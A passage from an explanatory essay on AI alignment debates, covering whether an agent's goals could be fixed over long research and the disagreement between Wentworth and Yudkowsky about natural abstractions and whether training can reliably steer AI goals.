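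The first commenter accepted this for ten minutes of work but not for fifty years. He argued that the person would keep wondering why they were working on this problem, and that an edit to stop the wondering would also damage the open-ended curiosity needed to solve it. After more thought, he became somewhat more optimistic about well-defined research problems, though he still found human values a much stranger target. The dispute is about how future AI systems will plan. Evidence from people can't settle it because developers may build systems with a more explicit place for goals than humans have.

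Wentworth has also tried to identify where he disagrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, his best guess was that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis and expects AI systems to have alien concepts, at least where it matters. In his reply, Yudkowsky expressed doubts about whether values are natural concepts, but attributed more of the disagreement to his view of training. He doubts that machine learning can reliably point a system in any direction its builders choose, even if a reasonably small mapping from people's intentions to the system's concepts exists during training.
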